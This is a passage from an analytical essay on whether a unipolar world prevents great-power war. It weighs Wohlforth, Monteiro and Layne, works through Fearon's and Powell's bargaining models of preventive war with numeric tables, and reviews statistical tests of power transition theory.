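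Wohlforth's argument depends on parity being a requirement for major war, as it is in Organski's theory but not in Gilpin's. Gilpin named a mismatch between a state's privileges and its power as the necessary cause, and in his account Sparta's fear of Athenian growth was enough to bring on a war. A state with 40 percent of the leader's power could provoke the same fear if it were growing very fast, and formal models of shifting power treat the speed of change as a possible cause of war in its own right. Gilpin's theory therefore supports only the conclusion that a large and steady gap is safe.

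The first step of the argument is also open to doubt. A weaker state may attack without expecting to win an all-out war if it hopes the stronger one will settle early. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although the American economy was several times larger, and Japanese leaders hoped for a negotiated peace. The case shows that a state can go to war with the leading one without being near parity, but it does not refute Wohlforth, because the world was not unipolar in 1941 and Japan had powerful allies.

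The second step treats a state's total resources as the measure of its chance of winning. But most fighting happens in a particular place, and strength declines with distance. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, accept that other powers can contest American forces in or near their own territory, especially where they have nuclear weapons. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, a critic of Brooks and Wohlforth goes further, arguing that a country does not need the best technology to influence major decisions, only a sufficient amount of adequate quality. If so, a state well short of global parity could fight the leading state over leadership of its own region. Whether that counts as a hegemonic war depends on whether the loser would also lose its place in the wider system.

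### One great power, by definition

Monteiro defines a unipolar system as one with a single great power. A war between great powers needs at least two of them, so the definition rules out such wars, and Monteiro accepts that they are impossible in a unipolar world. But no fact about how states behave follows from this. If China and India fought a large war tomorrow, it would count under the definition as a war between two "major powers", not as a great-power war.

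Wohlforth partly escapes this objection. In the 1999 passage he writes of security competition among "the other great powers", so he counts states other than the United States as great powers. His claim that they will seldom fight one another, or the United States, could therefore turn out to be false. To compare the periods fairly, one would fix a single list of states in advance, such as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India, and count how often any two of them fought before and after 1991.

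The choice of definition can also make unipolarity look worse than it is. Monteiro calls unipolarity the most conflict-prone of all systems, based on the share of years that great powers spend at war. Wohlforth objects that, with the United States as the only great power after 1990, this measure is a roundabout way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". If only one country counts as a great power, there can be no wars between great powers, but that country's war record also stands for the whole class.

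A similar problem affects the claim that nobody balances against a unipolar leader. Wohlforth describes a unipolar system as one in which "a counterbalance is impossible", in a definition quoted by Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. By this definition, states cannot balance effectively under unipolarity, so the factual question is whether the United States has a lead that makes a counterbalance impossible. Wohlforth needs independent reasons for thinking it does, and he finds them in the burdens of alliances and in geography.

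### The leading state's own wars

Wohlforth's steps all concern what a challenger would do. Monteiro adds the choices of the leading state, which can defend the existing borders, alignments and distribution of power, try to change them in its favour, or disengage. He expects the first two strategies to draw it into wars with other states, and disengagement to allow wars among other states.

Monteiro argues that the states most at risk in a unipolar world are what he calls minor powers, which are too weak to deter the leading state. In a bipolar world the rival superpower might protect such a state, but in a unipolar world it has no such patron. If it refuses to accommodate the leader, it must defend itself, perhaps by acquiring nuclear weapons, and the leader may attack to stop it. Monteiro notes that the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989. Wohlforth concedes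 that his earlier work did not cover conflicts involving minor powers. He doubts that the lack of a patron matters as much as Monteiro thinks, because alliances can also spread and prolong wars, and many scholars believe that superpower rivalry made regional wars deadlier during the Cold War.

These wars do not contradict the claim that unipolarity removes war over leadership, but they limit what "peaceful" can mean. They also raise the question of why the leading state does not attack stronger rivals too. Monteiro defines a major power as a state with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, and his examples are all nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons alone might therefore explain the peace between the United States and Russia or China, regardless of the size of the power gap.

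### Layne's challengers and Wohlforth's threshold

Christopher Layne has long argued that unipolarity produces its own challengers. A very strong state alarms others even if it has no plans to conquer them, so they build up their power and its lead shrinks. History seems to support him, since large coalitions opposed Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Nazi Germany when each bid for dominance in Europe.

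Wohlforth answers in his chapter of Ikenberry's volume that such coalitions are harder to build than the list suggests. By May 1811, five coalitions against France had failed in fifteen years of war. Each member benefits when the others restrain the dominant state, whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to hold back. Wohlforth adds that beyond some threshold of concentrated power, balancing becomes so costly that other states give it up, and he thinks the United States has passed that threshold.

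Geography lowers the threshold further. European states united against rulers who were their neighbours, whereas the United States lies across an ocean from every other potential pole. Suppose it has 100 units of power, and three states on another continent have 40, 30 and 25. Together they come close to parity with 95, but without the smallest they have only 70. The smallest may fear the strongest of the three, which shares its continent, more than it fears the distant leader. If the strongest arms until it has 60, the other two, whose combined power is 55, are more likely to ask the leader for protection than to join their neighbour. A state that tries to match the leader therefore first provokes its neighbours to balance against it.

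To make his test harder, Wohlforth analysed current politics as if only the distribution of resources had changed since the eighteenth century. He set aside nuclear weapons, democracy and trade, which other scholars use to explain why no state balanced against the United States. He also cited military budgets at constant prices. Between 1995 and 2000, German spending fell from 35 to 33 billion dollars and French spending from 49 to 40 billion. Chinese spending rose from 14 to 23 billion, and Russian and Japanese spending rose by about one billion each. The United States spent 281 billion in 2000.

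Layne admitted in 2006 that he and Waltz had been wrong to predict a quick return to several great powers. He gave three reasons. Other major powers felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. Domestic problems held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. And opposing a state that already dominates is harder than stopping one that is still rising, which is close to Wohlforth's own point. Layne still thought his reasoning sound and saw China's rise as its first confirmation. He granted that balance-of-power theory gives no way to tell how long a new balance takes to form, which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

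Layne and Wohlforth also disagree about what counts as balancing. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne accuses defenders of American primacy of treating the absence of a new balance as proof that nobody was trying to create one. He points to countries that use diplomacy and international law to restrain the United States, or build up their own forces so that they can act independently. Wohlforth regards much of this as symbolic because it does not narrow the power gap. Wohlforth's standard is better suited to the question of war over leadership, because a diplomatic protest does not bring a challenger closer to parity.

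One strategy on Layne's list does meet that standard. He calls it "economic prebalancing", in which a state puts off an arms race until it has closed the economic and technological gap, and he thinks China was doing this. The difficulty of forming alliances does not stop such a state, because it needs no allies to grow, as Organski had pointed out in 1958. Geography is still a disadvantage, because its neighbours may arm or turn to the United States as it rises, but they can only offset its growth, not prevent it.

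Wohlforth claimed in 1999 that no state was likely to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades. Degterev and colleagues estimate that China overtook the United States in price-adjusted GDP only fifteen years later, though GDP is one of several elements of power and the size of the remaining gap is disputed. Layne was no more accurate about timing when he suggested in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997) that the United States could sustain its dominant position for perhaps another decade.

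### How the gap ends

Wohlforth's account of peace applies only while no challenger is near parity. Once one approaches it, the cause of war he considered absent returns, and his argument gives no reason to expect that the challenger will overtake the leader peacefully. If he is right about status, the danger grows as the ranking becomes less clear. Ikenberry and colleagues, Wohlforth among them, say that unipolarity will eventually give way to another distribution of power. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, expects the change of system itself to disrupt existing patterns of rivalry and conflict.

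A leading state that accepts Wohlforth's argument also has a reason to preserve the power gap, and it may choose dangerous means of doing so. A 1992 American defence planning document set the goal of preventing new great-power rivals from emerging in Europe and East Asia. Layne thinks a dominant state that wants to stay dominant must keep weakening actual and potential rivals. Wohlforth sees more room for restraint. He notes that the Korean and Vietnam wars led Washington to rely more on proxies and covert operations, and that the Iraq war might have a similar effect.

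A leading state can keep its lead in three ways: its rival can grow more slowly, its own economy can grow faster, or it can launch a preventive attack. Only the attack is an act of war, and its appeal depends on whether the leading state thinks the other two ways will work. Layne took Beijing's talk of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that Chinese leaders feared the United States would attack before China could turn its economic potential into military power. If he was right, the state most likely to close the gap did not feel safe while the gap was wide.

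## Formal models: whether parity or the speed of change causes war

A leading state that expects to lose its lead may want to attack a rival that is still far weaker. Whether an attack makes sense depends on how much the leading state would lose by waiting and on what the rival can offer it in return for waiting. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They specify what each state wants and can do, then work out when war follows. This lets them check whether an argument about parity is logically consistent and which assumptions it needs, but not whether real wars began this way.

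### Why a deal usually exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, two states would do better to agree beforehand on the division that fighting would produce and keep what the war would destroy. In his example, two players must split $100, but each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

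A deal exists at other odds too. If one player would win nine times out of ten, that player can expect to gain $70 by fighting and the other to lose $10, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger player more than $70. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A change in power shifts this range but does not eliminate it. So neither parity nor preponderance can explain a war between states that agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep an agreement.

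Fearon's result needs three assumptions: the states accept that there is one true probability of victory, they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they can divide what they are disputing. He doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, since states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even an indivisible prize would not explain war. Two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. Powell argues that they fight instead because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

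Two explanations remain for why states with sensible leaders might fight, and one is private information. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting and no split satisfies both. Telling each other the truth may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. According to Fearon, Japan could not convince Russia of the quality of its forces before the war of 1904 by announcing it, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

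The other explanation is the commitment problem. Fearon thinks the usual argument for preventive war is incomplete, because the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, and it could offer concessions, now and in the future, to avoid one. A preventive war makes sense only if the declining state cannot rely on those offers.

### What a rising state can promise

Powell gives a general condition for when such offers fail. The following example applies it with the one-off costs of war that Fearon uses.

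Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each gives the next period's benefits a weight *d*, less than 1, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and a war in any later period with probability *q*. War costs the declining state *a* and the rising state *b*, in units of one period's benefits. Fighting now is then worth

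*p*/(1 − *d*) − *a*

to the declining state. To prevent the attack, the rising state can give up everything in the current period, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of later benefits, but it will not keep a promise that leaves it with less than it could get by fighting later, which is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*) − *b*. The most it can credibly offer is everything now and whatever is left over afterwards:

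1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) + *b*].

The declining state fights if the value of fighting now is greater than this offer. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives the condition for war:

*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *a* + *db*).

With *d* = 0.9 and both costs at 0.5, the stream of benefits is worth 10 and the right-hand side is 0.195. The table applies the condition to four cases.

| Declining state's chance of winning now | Its chance next period | Value of fighting now | Rival's best credible offer | *p* − *dq* (war if above 0.195) | Result |
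|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 6.50 | 6.85 | 0.160 | Peace |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 6.50 | 6.40 | 0.205 | War |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 9.00 | 8.65 | 0.230 | War |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 0.185 | Peace |

A state whose chance of winning a war falls from 0.95 to 0.80 goes to war, even though it would still be four times as likely as its rival to win next period. A state that starts at 0.50 and loses the same 15 points does not. The most the rival can offer in the current period is all of the benefits, which is a small gain for a state that could take 95 percent of them by force and a large one for a state that could take only half. With these numbers, a fall of about 11 points is enough to cause war from a starting chance of 0.95, about 14 points from 0.70, and about 16 points from 0.50.

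If the odds never change, *q* equals *p* and the left-hand side becomes (1 − *d*)*p*, which is always smaller than the right-hand side, so there is no war at any distribution of power. This supports Wohlforth's claim that a lead is peaceful as long as it lasts, but it also implies that lasting parity is as peaceful as a large lead. It therefore counts against Organski's claim that parity is dangerous, unless something other than a shift in power makes it so.

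In this model, the expectation that a lead will last helps keep the peace, so Wohlforth's two claims about the American lead are connected. If American leaders believed the lead would soon shrink quickly, they would have a reason to attack while it was still large. Wohlforth's argument does not cover such a war, because he asks only whether a challenger has any prospect of winning.

### How fast is too fast

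The same total decline is less dangerous when it takes longer. Suppose the rising state makes its best offer, which is to take nothing until the fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is complete. If the fall takes three periods, the offer is worth 8.91 to the declining state, less than the 9 it expects from fighting. If it takes four, the offer is worth 9.02, just enough to keep the peace.

The model can use real growth rates if we assume, crudely, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined resources. The two invented states from the start of this account have 100 and 40 units of power. With ten-year periods, a weight of 0.9 means that leaders discount the future by about 1 percent a year, and each side's war cost equals five years of benefits. If the weaker state grows by 7 percent a year and the stronger by 2 percent, the stronger state's chance of winning falls from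 0.71 to 0.61 over the decade. *p* − *dq* is then 0.167, so a peaceful deal exists. If the weaker state instead grows by 15 percent a year, the stronger state's chance falls to 0.43, *p* − *dq* is 0.33, and no deal can prevent war.

In the bargaining model, the faster rise is more dangerous even though it shortens the time near parity, and the danger comes before parity. The calculation assumes that the odds stop changing after ten years. If the weaker state kept growing faster, the stronger one would have even more reason to attack early. A growth rate of 15 percent is far above what large economies have usually managed, so the result would matter most if something like AI made one country grow at an unprecedented rate. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), a thesis submitted for both a bachelor's and a master's degree, finds that faster shifts in power were associated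 with a higher probability of war between pairs of states from 1821 to 2001.

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it does not expect the rival ever to attack it. He gives the example of Austria and Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was strong. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon concludes that preventive thinking made them more willing to risk war and does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

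### What the result depends on

The word "peace" in the table means only that some credible deal exists. It does not mean that the two states will find it, or that the rising state will be so generous. In Fearon's own version, the rising state makes all the demands, so after the shift in power it leaves its rival with no more than the rival could get by fighting. Stated in terms of the declining state's chances, his condition for war is

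*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*) + *a*(1 − *d*)².

With the same numbers, the right-hand side falls to 0.105, and all four cases in the table end in war. The danger of a shift therefore depends partly on which state will have the advantage in later bargaining, which is hard to know beforehand.

The way the model counts the cost of war matters even more. With one-off costs, the threshold for war shrinks towards zero as leaders become more patient, because a single payment is small beside benefits that last for ever. Very patient leaders would then fight over almost any decline. Powell points out this weakness and suggests a more natural assumption, that war destroys a share *s* of all future benefits. The declining state then fights only if

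(1 − *s*)[*p* + *d*(1 − *q*)] > 1.

If *s* is 10 percent and *d* is still 0.9, only the fall from 0.95 to 0.80 leads to war. For very patient states, the fall must be larger than *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 11 points if war destroys a tenth of the benefits and 43 points if it destroys three tenths. If war destroys half or more, no shift in power is large enough to cause it. A nuclear war between great powers would very likely destroy at least that much. A fast shift in power might therefore not lead to war between nuclear powers, unless the declining state's leaders believed they could win without provoking nuclear retaliation.

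The model also has only two states and treats each as a single actor. Powell shows that rivalry between factions inside a state can cause war even when the distribution of power between states is stable. A faction that expects victory abroad to keep it in office may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a small share of a richer country at peace. Its domestic rival cannot credibly promise to share power later.

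One feature of the model supports Wohlforth's argument: a weak state's threat to fight later matters only if it has a reasonable chance of winning. With the numbers above, that chance must be more than 5 percent, so a leading state whose own chance will stay above 95 percent has nothing to fear from its rival's growth. If the American lead in 1999 was so large that even fast growth would have left every rival below that threshold for decades, the United States would have had no reason to attack any of them early. Whether the lead was ever that large depends on military strength, and total output is a poor guide to it, particularly for a war fought close to a rival's own coast.

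Powell also describes a cause of war that needs no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find that this costs more than removing the threat. In 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that paying for an adequate deterrent against the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of the two states prefers war when their combined military spending takes up a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy. This result holds if leaders are very patient and striking first brings no military advantage.

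A large lead probably reduces this danger. American military spending was less than half as large a share of output in 2009 as in the 1950s and 1960s, and war against a major power would have destroyed far more. The danger is probably greater when the leading state faces a small state that is trying to get nuclear weapons, because the leading state would lose little in a war and containment could go on for decades.

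### Power and benefits out of step

In the models so far, power changes. In the earlier *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) kept it fixed and asked whether war is more likely when two states are equal or unequal. Two states bargain over territory. One proposes a division, and the other can accept it, attack, or make a counterproposal, and so on. Both know the odds of victory, but neither knows how willing the other is to fight. Without that uncertainty, there would be no war in this model.

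Powell agrees with Organski that a weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but he adds that a stronger state will demand more. The first effect reduces the risk of war, while the second, which balance-of-power theorists had stressed, raises it. He finds that the probability of war depends on the gap between each state's share of the benefits and the share it could expect to win by force. When the gap is small, neither state can gain enough to outweigh the losses from fighting, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap grows, war generally becomes more likely.

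Suppose a rising state holds 20 percent of a disputed territory and its losses from a war would equal 10 percent of the territory's value. It has a reason to fight once its chance of winning passes 30 percent, well short of parity. If the leading state had agreed to raise its share to 40 percent, it would have no reason to fight even with a 50 percent chance of winning. Concessions therefore remove the reason to fight, as Organski hoped they would, without any assumption about how the rising state feels about the international order. Powell compares this result with Gilpin's view that hegemonic wars come from a mismatch between power and the division of benefits left by the previous war.

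Powell's model supports neither of the older schools. In it, equality is safest only if the benefits are also equally divided. The probability of war is highest when power is very unequal, because the more one-sided power becomes, the further it can be from the existing division of benefits. A study that measures only power could therefore easily find no consistent pattern, and Powell notes that earlier statistical studies had contradicted one another.

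If Powell is right, Wohlforth's inference that a unipolar world is safe holds only when the leading state already has privileges that match its strength. If it gained its lead suddenly, as the United States did when the Soviet Union collapsed, existing arrangements may still reflect the old balance of power, and the leading state becomes the one with a reason to demand changes. How often such demands lead to war depends on whether weaker states give way. Powell's model leaves out nuclear weapons, which might make a leading state more cautious. It also holds power fixed, so it cannot show whether a slow adjustment of benefits would keep pace with a fast shift in power.

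### Uncertainty near parity

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, offers a reason why parity itself might be dangerous. In his model, a challenger makes a single demand without knowing the least that the defender would accept. He argues that the states' private information differs most when they are nearly equal, so the challenger is more likely to demand too much, which makes militarised conflict more likely. He reports that his statistical tests support this.

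Mistakes about strength can be more serious when states are nearly equal. Suppose again that a state's chance of winning equals its share of combined strength, and that it underestimates its rival by 20 percent. If the two are equal, it puts its chance at about 56 percent instead of 50, an error of almost 6 points. If it is five times as strong as its rival, it puts its chance at 86 percent instead of 83, an error of about 3 points. Reed's result therefore supports Wohlforth's claim that a clear gap prevents wars that begin by mistake.

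This support depends on what the states are uncertain about. Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out that Reed's states are uncertain about the probability of victory, whereas Fearon used the same bargaining model with uncertainty about the costs of war. There is no obvious reason why a government should know less about its rival's willingness to suffer when the two are equally strong, since a leading state can be just as wrong about how much a small country will endure. Powell summarises an unpublished 1992 paper in which Fearon found that the distribution of power had no effect on the likelihood of war. Powell also discusses a model by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, who found war least likely when power was uneven.

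The formal argument that parity is dangerous depends largely on governments misjudging who would win. Satellites and other intelligence may make such mistakes rarer by showing how many ships and missiles a rival has, but they are less useful for judging the quality of its troops or new weapons untested in war. Reed's argument is probably strongest when the sources of military power are changing, because governments then have the least experience to judge by.

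### Shifts that rivals can see coming

Fearon's and Powell's examples treat a rising state's growth as outside its control. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from governments' decisions to arm. If a rival can see such a decision and would respond with a preventive war, the government has good reason not to arm, so power does not shift and there is no war.

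War becomes possible when a state can arm in secret. It may hope to acquire new weapons before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes when the state was not arming. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. They also find that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that is not arming.

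In their model, a state with a very large lead, such as the leader of a unipolar world, can make a believable threat of preventive war and so deter rivals from arming openly. But the same lead means it would lose little by attacking a weak state it suspects of arming, which fits Monteiro's argument that small states opposed to the leader are in the most danger under unipolarity. Better inspection would help in either case, because a state that can prove it is not arming gives its rival less reason to attack.

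This applies less to a great power that is rising through economic growth than to one that is arming. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some sources of its new strength, and that states in classical European politics sometimes accepted compensating gains by their rivals for this reason. A government can trade away a province or cancel a weapon, but it is unlikely to hold back its whole economy to reassure a rival. It might agree not to turn its new wealth into arms, but it would still have the wealth and could break the agreement later. When a shift in power comes from economic growth, foreseeing it does not remove the commitment problem, and may give the declining state time to decide on war.

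## Statistical tests of parity and war

Organski thought parity was dangerous, while the bargaining models trace war to shifts in power. Political scientists can test these claims against each other by counting wars between pairs of states. If parity itself is dangerous, equal pairs should fight more often than unequal pairs, even when neither state is gaining on the other. If the shift is dangerous, wars should cluster among pairs in which one state passes the other. Scholars have made such counts since 1980, and most have linked overtaking to war, but they have had only a handful of separate wars to study.

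### Twenty cases in The War Ledger

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler studied the states strong enough to contend for the lead, measuring power by gross national product, which is close to GDP. Their table, reprinted in their 1989 chapter, treats each pair of contenders in each period as one case. One state was preponderant in four cases, and in six others the two states were near parity but neither overtook the other. None of these ten cases led to war. One state overtook the other in the remaining ten cases, and five of those led to war.

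If the five wars were distributed at random among the twenty cases, all four preponderance cases would stay peaceful 28 percent of the time (4,368 of 15,504 possible combinations). All five wars would fall in the overtaking group only 1.6 percent of the time (252 combinations).

The table is therefore fair evidence that overtaking is dangerous, but hardly any evidence that preponderance is safe. All four cases of preponderance were peaceful, but that would happen about 6 percent of the time even if preponderance led to war half the time. The six cases of stable parity were also all peaceful. Fearon's and Powell's models, in which lasting equality is as safe as a lasting lead, fit that result better than the claim that parity is dangerous in itself.

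The 1.6 percent figure is also valid only if the cases are independent of one another. But a world war can set several pairs of states fighting within days, for connected reasons, and each pair counts as a separate case. If the five warring pairs came from only three wars, and each war counted once, there would be 18 cases, eight of them with overtaking. All three wars would then fall in the overtaking group by chance about 7 percent of the time.

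### A second test with 119 pairs

Organski and Kugler found a link between overtaking and war only among contenders, not among the great powers as a whole. Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised serious objections to the earlier procedure and repeated the analysis with different data. They found a statistically significant link both among the three or four strongest states and among all major powers.

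Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, used the power scores that Doran and Parsons had built at five-year intervals for their study of power cycles. They divided 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly 20 years to avoid choosing periods to suit the dates of wars, although two still end in 1914 and 1939. In each period, they classified every pair of major powers as unequal if the two scores differed by 20 percent or more in any year with data, equal if they stayed closer than that, and overtaking if one state passed the other.

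| Relation between the two states | *The War Ledger*: wars among contenders | Second test: wars among all major powers | Second test: wars among the three or four strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance, or unequal | 0 of 4 | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Near equality, no overtaking | 0 of 6 | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Overtaking | 5 of 10 (50%) | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

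Among all major powers, pairs in which one state overtook the other fought about twice as often as other pairs. Among the strongest powers, they fought about three times as often. Equal pairs without an overtaking fought no more often than unequal ones. When Houweling and Siccama narrowed the definition of equality to a difference of 10 percent, only one of ten equal pairs fought, compared with 20 of 83 unequal pairs. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that equality is dangerous unless one state is overtaking the other.

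Wars between unequal states were common, however, with 17 in 75 pairs. This seems to contradict the claim that a power gap keeps the peace, but the result is weak evidence about a gap as wide as the one Wohlforth described in 1999. The test counts a state with 100 units of power and one with 79 as unequal, just like a state with 100 and one with 10, so the unequal group includes many pairs that a power transition theorist would place close to parity. The group also includes weaker states that entered a war alongside stronger allies.

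Among the strongest states, the link between overtaking and war is weaker than it looks from the percentages. If the eleven warring pairs were spread at random among the 36 pairs, eight or more would land in the overtaking group about 5 percent of the time. The eleven pairs also came from only five wars, which, judging by the list of states that fought in each period, were probably the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two World Wars and the Korean War. Each World War supplied three pairs, because Germany fought Britain, Russia and the United States both times.

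The result also depends on the rule for states that join the list of major powers. If a newcomer has a higher score than a state already on the list, Houweling and Siccama treat it as having overtaken that state. The United States joins in 1900 and China in 1950. China's wars with the United States and Britain in Korea therefore appear to count as wars after an overtaking, though China had not outgrown either country. One could defend the rule because China had just gained real strength by coming under a single government after decades of civil war and invasion. But if these two pairs were moved to the other groups, the overtaking group would have six wars in 15 pairs, and the other groups together would have five in 21. Chance would produce six or more wars in the overtaking group about a quarter of the time.

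Houweling and Siccama also asked whether states that had overtaken another state, or been overtaken, fought any top-ranking power, not just the one involved in the overtaking. Fourteen of 20 such states did, compared with two of the eight others. Those two were Britain in the Crimean War and the United States in the Second World War. Their opponents, Russia and Germany, had been through an overtaking, so Houweling and Siccama suggest that both cases could count as supporting the theory. They also explain five of the six states that went through an overtaking and stayed at peace. Two belonged to the Holy Alliance after 1815, and three (the United States, the Soviet Union and China after 1966) deterred one another with nuclear weapons.

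Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but a researcher who explains exceptions one by one after seeing them can make almost any pattern seem to hold. The appeal to nuclear weapons also conflicts with Organski's own view that they did not deter war.

### GDP or the composite index

Organski and Kugler had found a link between power transitions and war only for contenders, while Houweling and Siccama had found one for all major powers. The two studies used different methods, measures of power and lists of states, so it was unclear which of these explained the different results. In *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated Houweling and Siccama's analysis with both GDP and the Correlates of War composite index, and varied the list of major powers. They found substantial support for power transition theory,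 but its strength depended heavily on which measure they used and which states they included.

Whether the Cold War supports power transition theory depends on how power is measured. On the composite index, the Soviet Union passed the United States in the late 1960s and no war followed, which counts against the theory. In GDP, the Soviet Union never came near the United States, so the same years count as peaceful preponderance and support both Organski and Wohlforth. The Cold War is also the most important period for the claim that a unipolar world is peaceful, because there are so few other cases of a wide gap between nuclear powers.

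The composite index also has an arithmetic fault. For each component, such as steel output or the number of soldiers, it calculates a state's share of the total for all states, then averages the shares. When a new state joins the system, every total changes, which can change the ranking of two older states.

An index that averages states' shares of different resources can reverse the ranking of two states when a third enters. In an index of steel and soldiers, for example, state A might make 60 units of steel and have 40 units of soldiers, while state B makes 40 units of steel and has 55 of soldiers. If they are the only states, A leads with an average share of 51 percent to B's 49. If a third state enters with 100 units of steel and 5 of soldiers, A's average falls to 35 percent and B's to 37.5, so B now leads although neither state's steel or soldiers have changed. Multiplying each state's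 two shares and taking the square root, instead of averaging them, avoids the problem because the ratio between A and B then stays the same whichever states join.

Similar false overtakings can occur in real data, because the number of states has grown several-fold since 1816. The index also lacks military spending figures for about 14 percent of country-years between 1816 and 2001, and its figure for iron and steel production is zero in more than half. The index is therefore based on fewer components for small states, but the data for the leading powers are better.

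GDP avoids these faults but has its own. Estimates for the nineteenth century are rough, and a large poor country can have a high total GDP with little to spare for war. Two measures, two lists of states and three thresholds of equality give a researcher twelve versions of the same test. If the versions were independent and power had no effect on war, at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level about 46 percent of the time. The versions overlap, so the real figure is lower, but a single significant result should carry less weight than one that holds in most versions.

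### Allies

The tests described so far compare individual states. Kim (1989), in *Power, Alliance, and Major Wars, 1816-1975*, compared coalitions instead. He found that a major war was more likely when the two sides, including their allies, had about equal power, but not when the two individual states were equal. He found no support for the claims that overtaking leads to war or that the speed of growth matters.

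Kim's result agrees with neither balance-of-power theorists, who had expected equal coalitions to deter each other, nor power transition theorists, who had treated alliances as unimportant to the outbreak of major war. Organski himself, however, had compared the challenger and its allies with the leading state and its supporters, so Kim's test is closer to that part of the original theory than Organski and Kugler's table is. Kim later extended his work to earlier periods, and Fogg cites a 1992 article of his for the finding that power transitions led to wars among great powers as early as the 1600s.

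Kim studied the same years as Houweling and Siccama but disagreed with them about whether war is more likely when one state overtakes another in power. There were so few wars that classifying a handful of pairs of states differently is enough to produce the disagreement, and neither result is secure enough to rule out the other.

If Kim is right, the size of the leading state's lead does not keep the peace, because weaker rivals could combine to match it. Wohlforth's argument then depends mostly on his reply that rivals separated from the leading state by an ocean fear one another too much to combine. That reply would be less convincing for a rival that needed only one strong partner than for one that needed three.

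Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, also found that alliances and resources have different effects. He studied the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and separated two things that scholars call bipolarity. The wars that broke out were smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when alliances were clustered into two blocs. A measure that mixes the two could easily show no effect. The result about alliances fits Gilpin's view that a system split into two blocs is one step from hegemonic war.

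### Measuring dissatisfaction

Power transition theory treats parity as a cause of war only when the challenger is dissatisfied, so a test that measures only power leaves out half the theory. Houweling and Siccama knew of no study of what leaders said about their country's position while one state was overtaking another. They also doubted that stated aims would help, because people often discover what they are fighting for only during the war.

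Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, inferred states' commitment to changing or keeping the existing order from extraordinary military build-ups rather than from what leaders said. They took a challenger that was building up faster than the leading state to be committed to change, and a leading state that was building up faster than the challenger to be committed to keeping the order. They found that war became significantly more likely when a challenger reached parity and its build-up also exceeded the leading state's. This held for contenders among the major powers and for a group of minor powers.

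Researchers can observe a build-up before a war starts, so a scholar who used it to measure satisfaction could not call a state satisfied merely because it had stayed at peace.

It is much less clear that a build-up measures dissatisfaction. A government may arm because it resents the international order, but also because it fears an attack or has already decided to fight. In the last case the build-up predicts war but does not explain why the state chose it. Fear is an equally serious problem, because a challenger with no complaint about the rules would still have good reason to arm if a declining leading state began to threaten a preventive war. Lemke and Werner would then count that challenger as dissatisfied, although Fearon would see the situation as a commitment problem.

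Other researchers have compared alliances instead, counting a state as satisfied if its allies are similar to the leading state's. This measure is less likely to reflect mere preparation for war, but it changes slowly. It also assumes that a state chooses its allies based on its view of the international order, when it may choose them for protection against a neighbour.

### Regional hierarchies and very large samples

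Because great powers have fought so few wars with each other, some scholars looked for more cases elsewhere. Lemke and Werner treat the world as a set of hierarchies, in which the strongest state in a region plays the part the leading state plays worldwide. A regional challenger can then fight over the regional order even if it could never threaten the global one.

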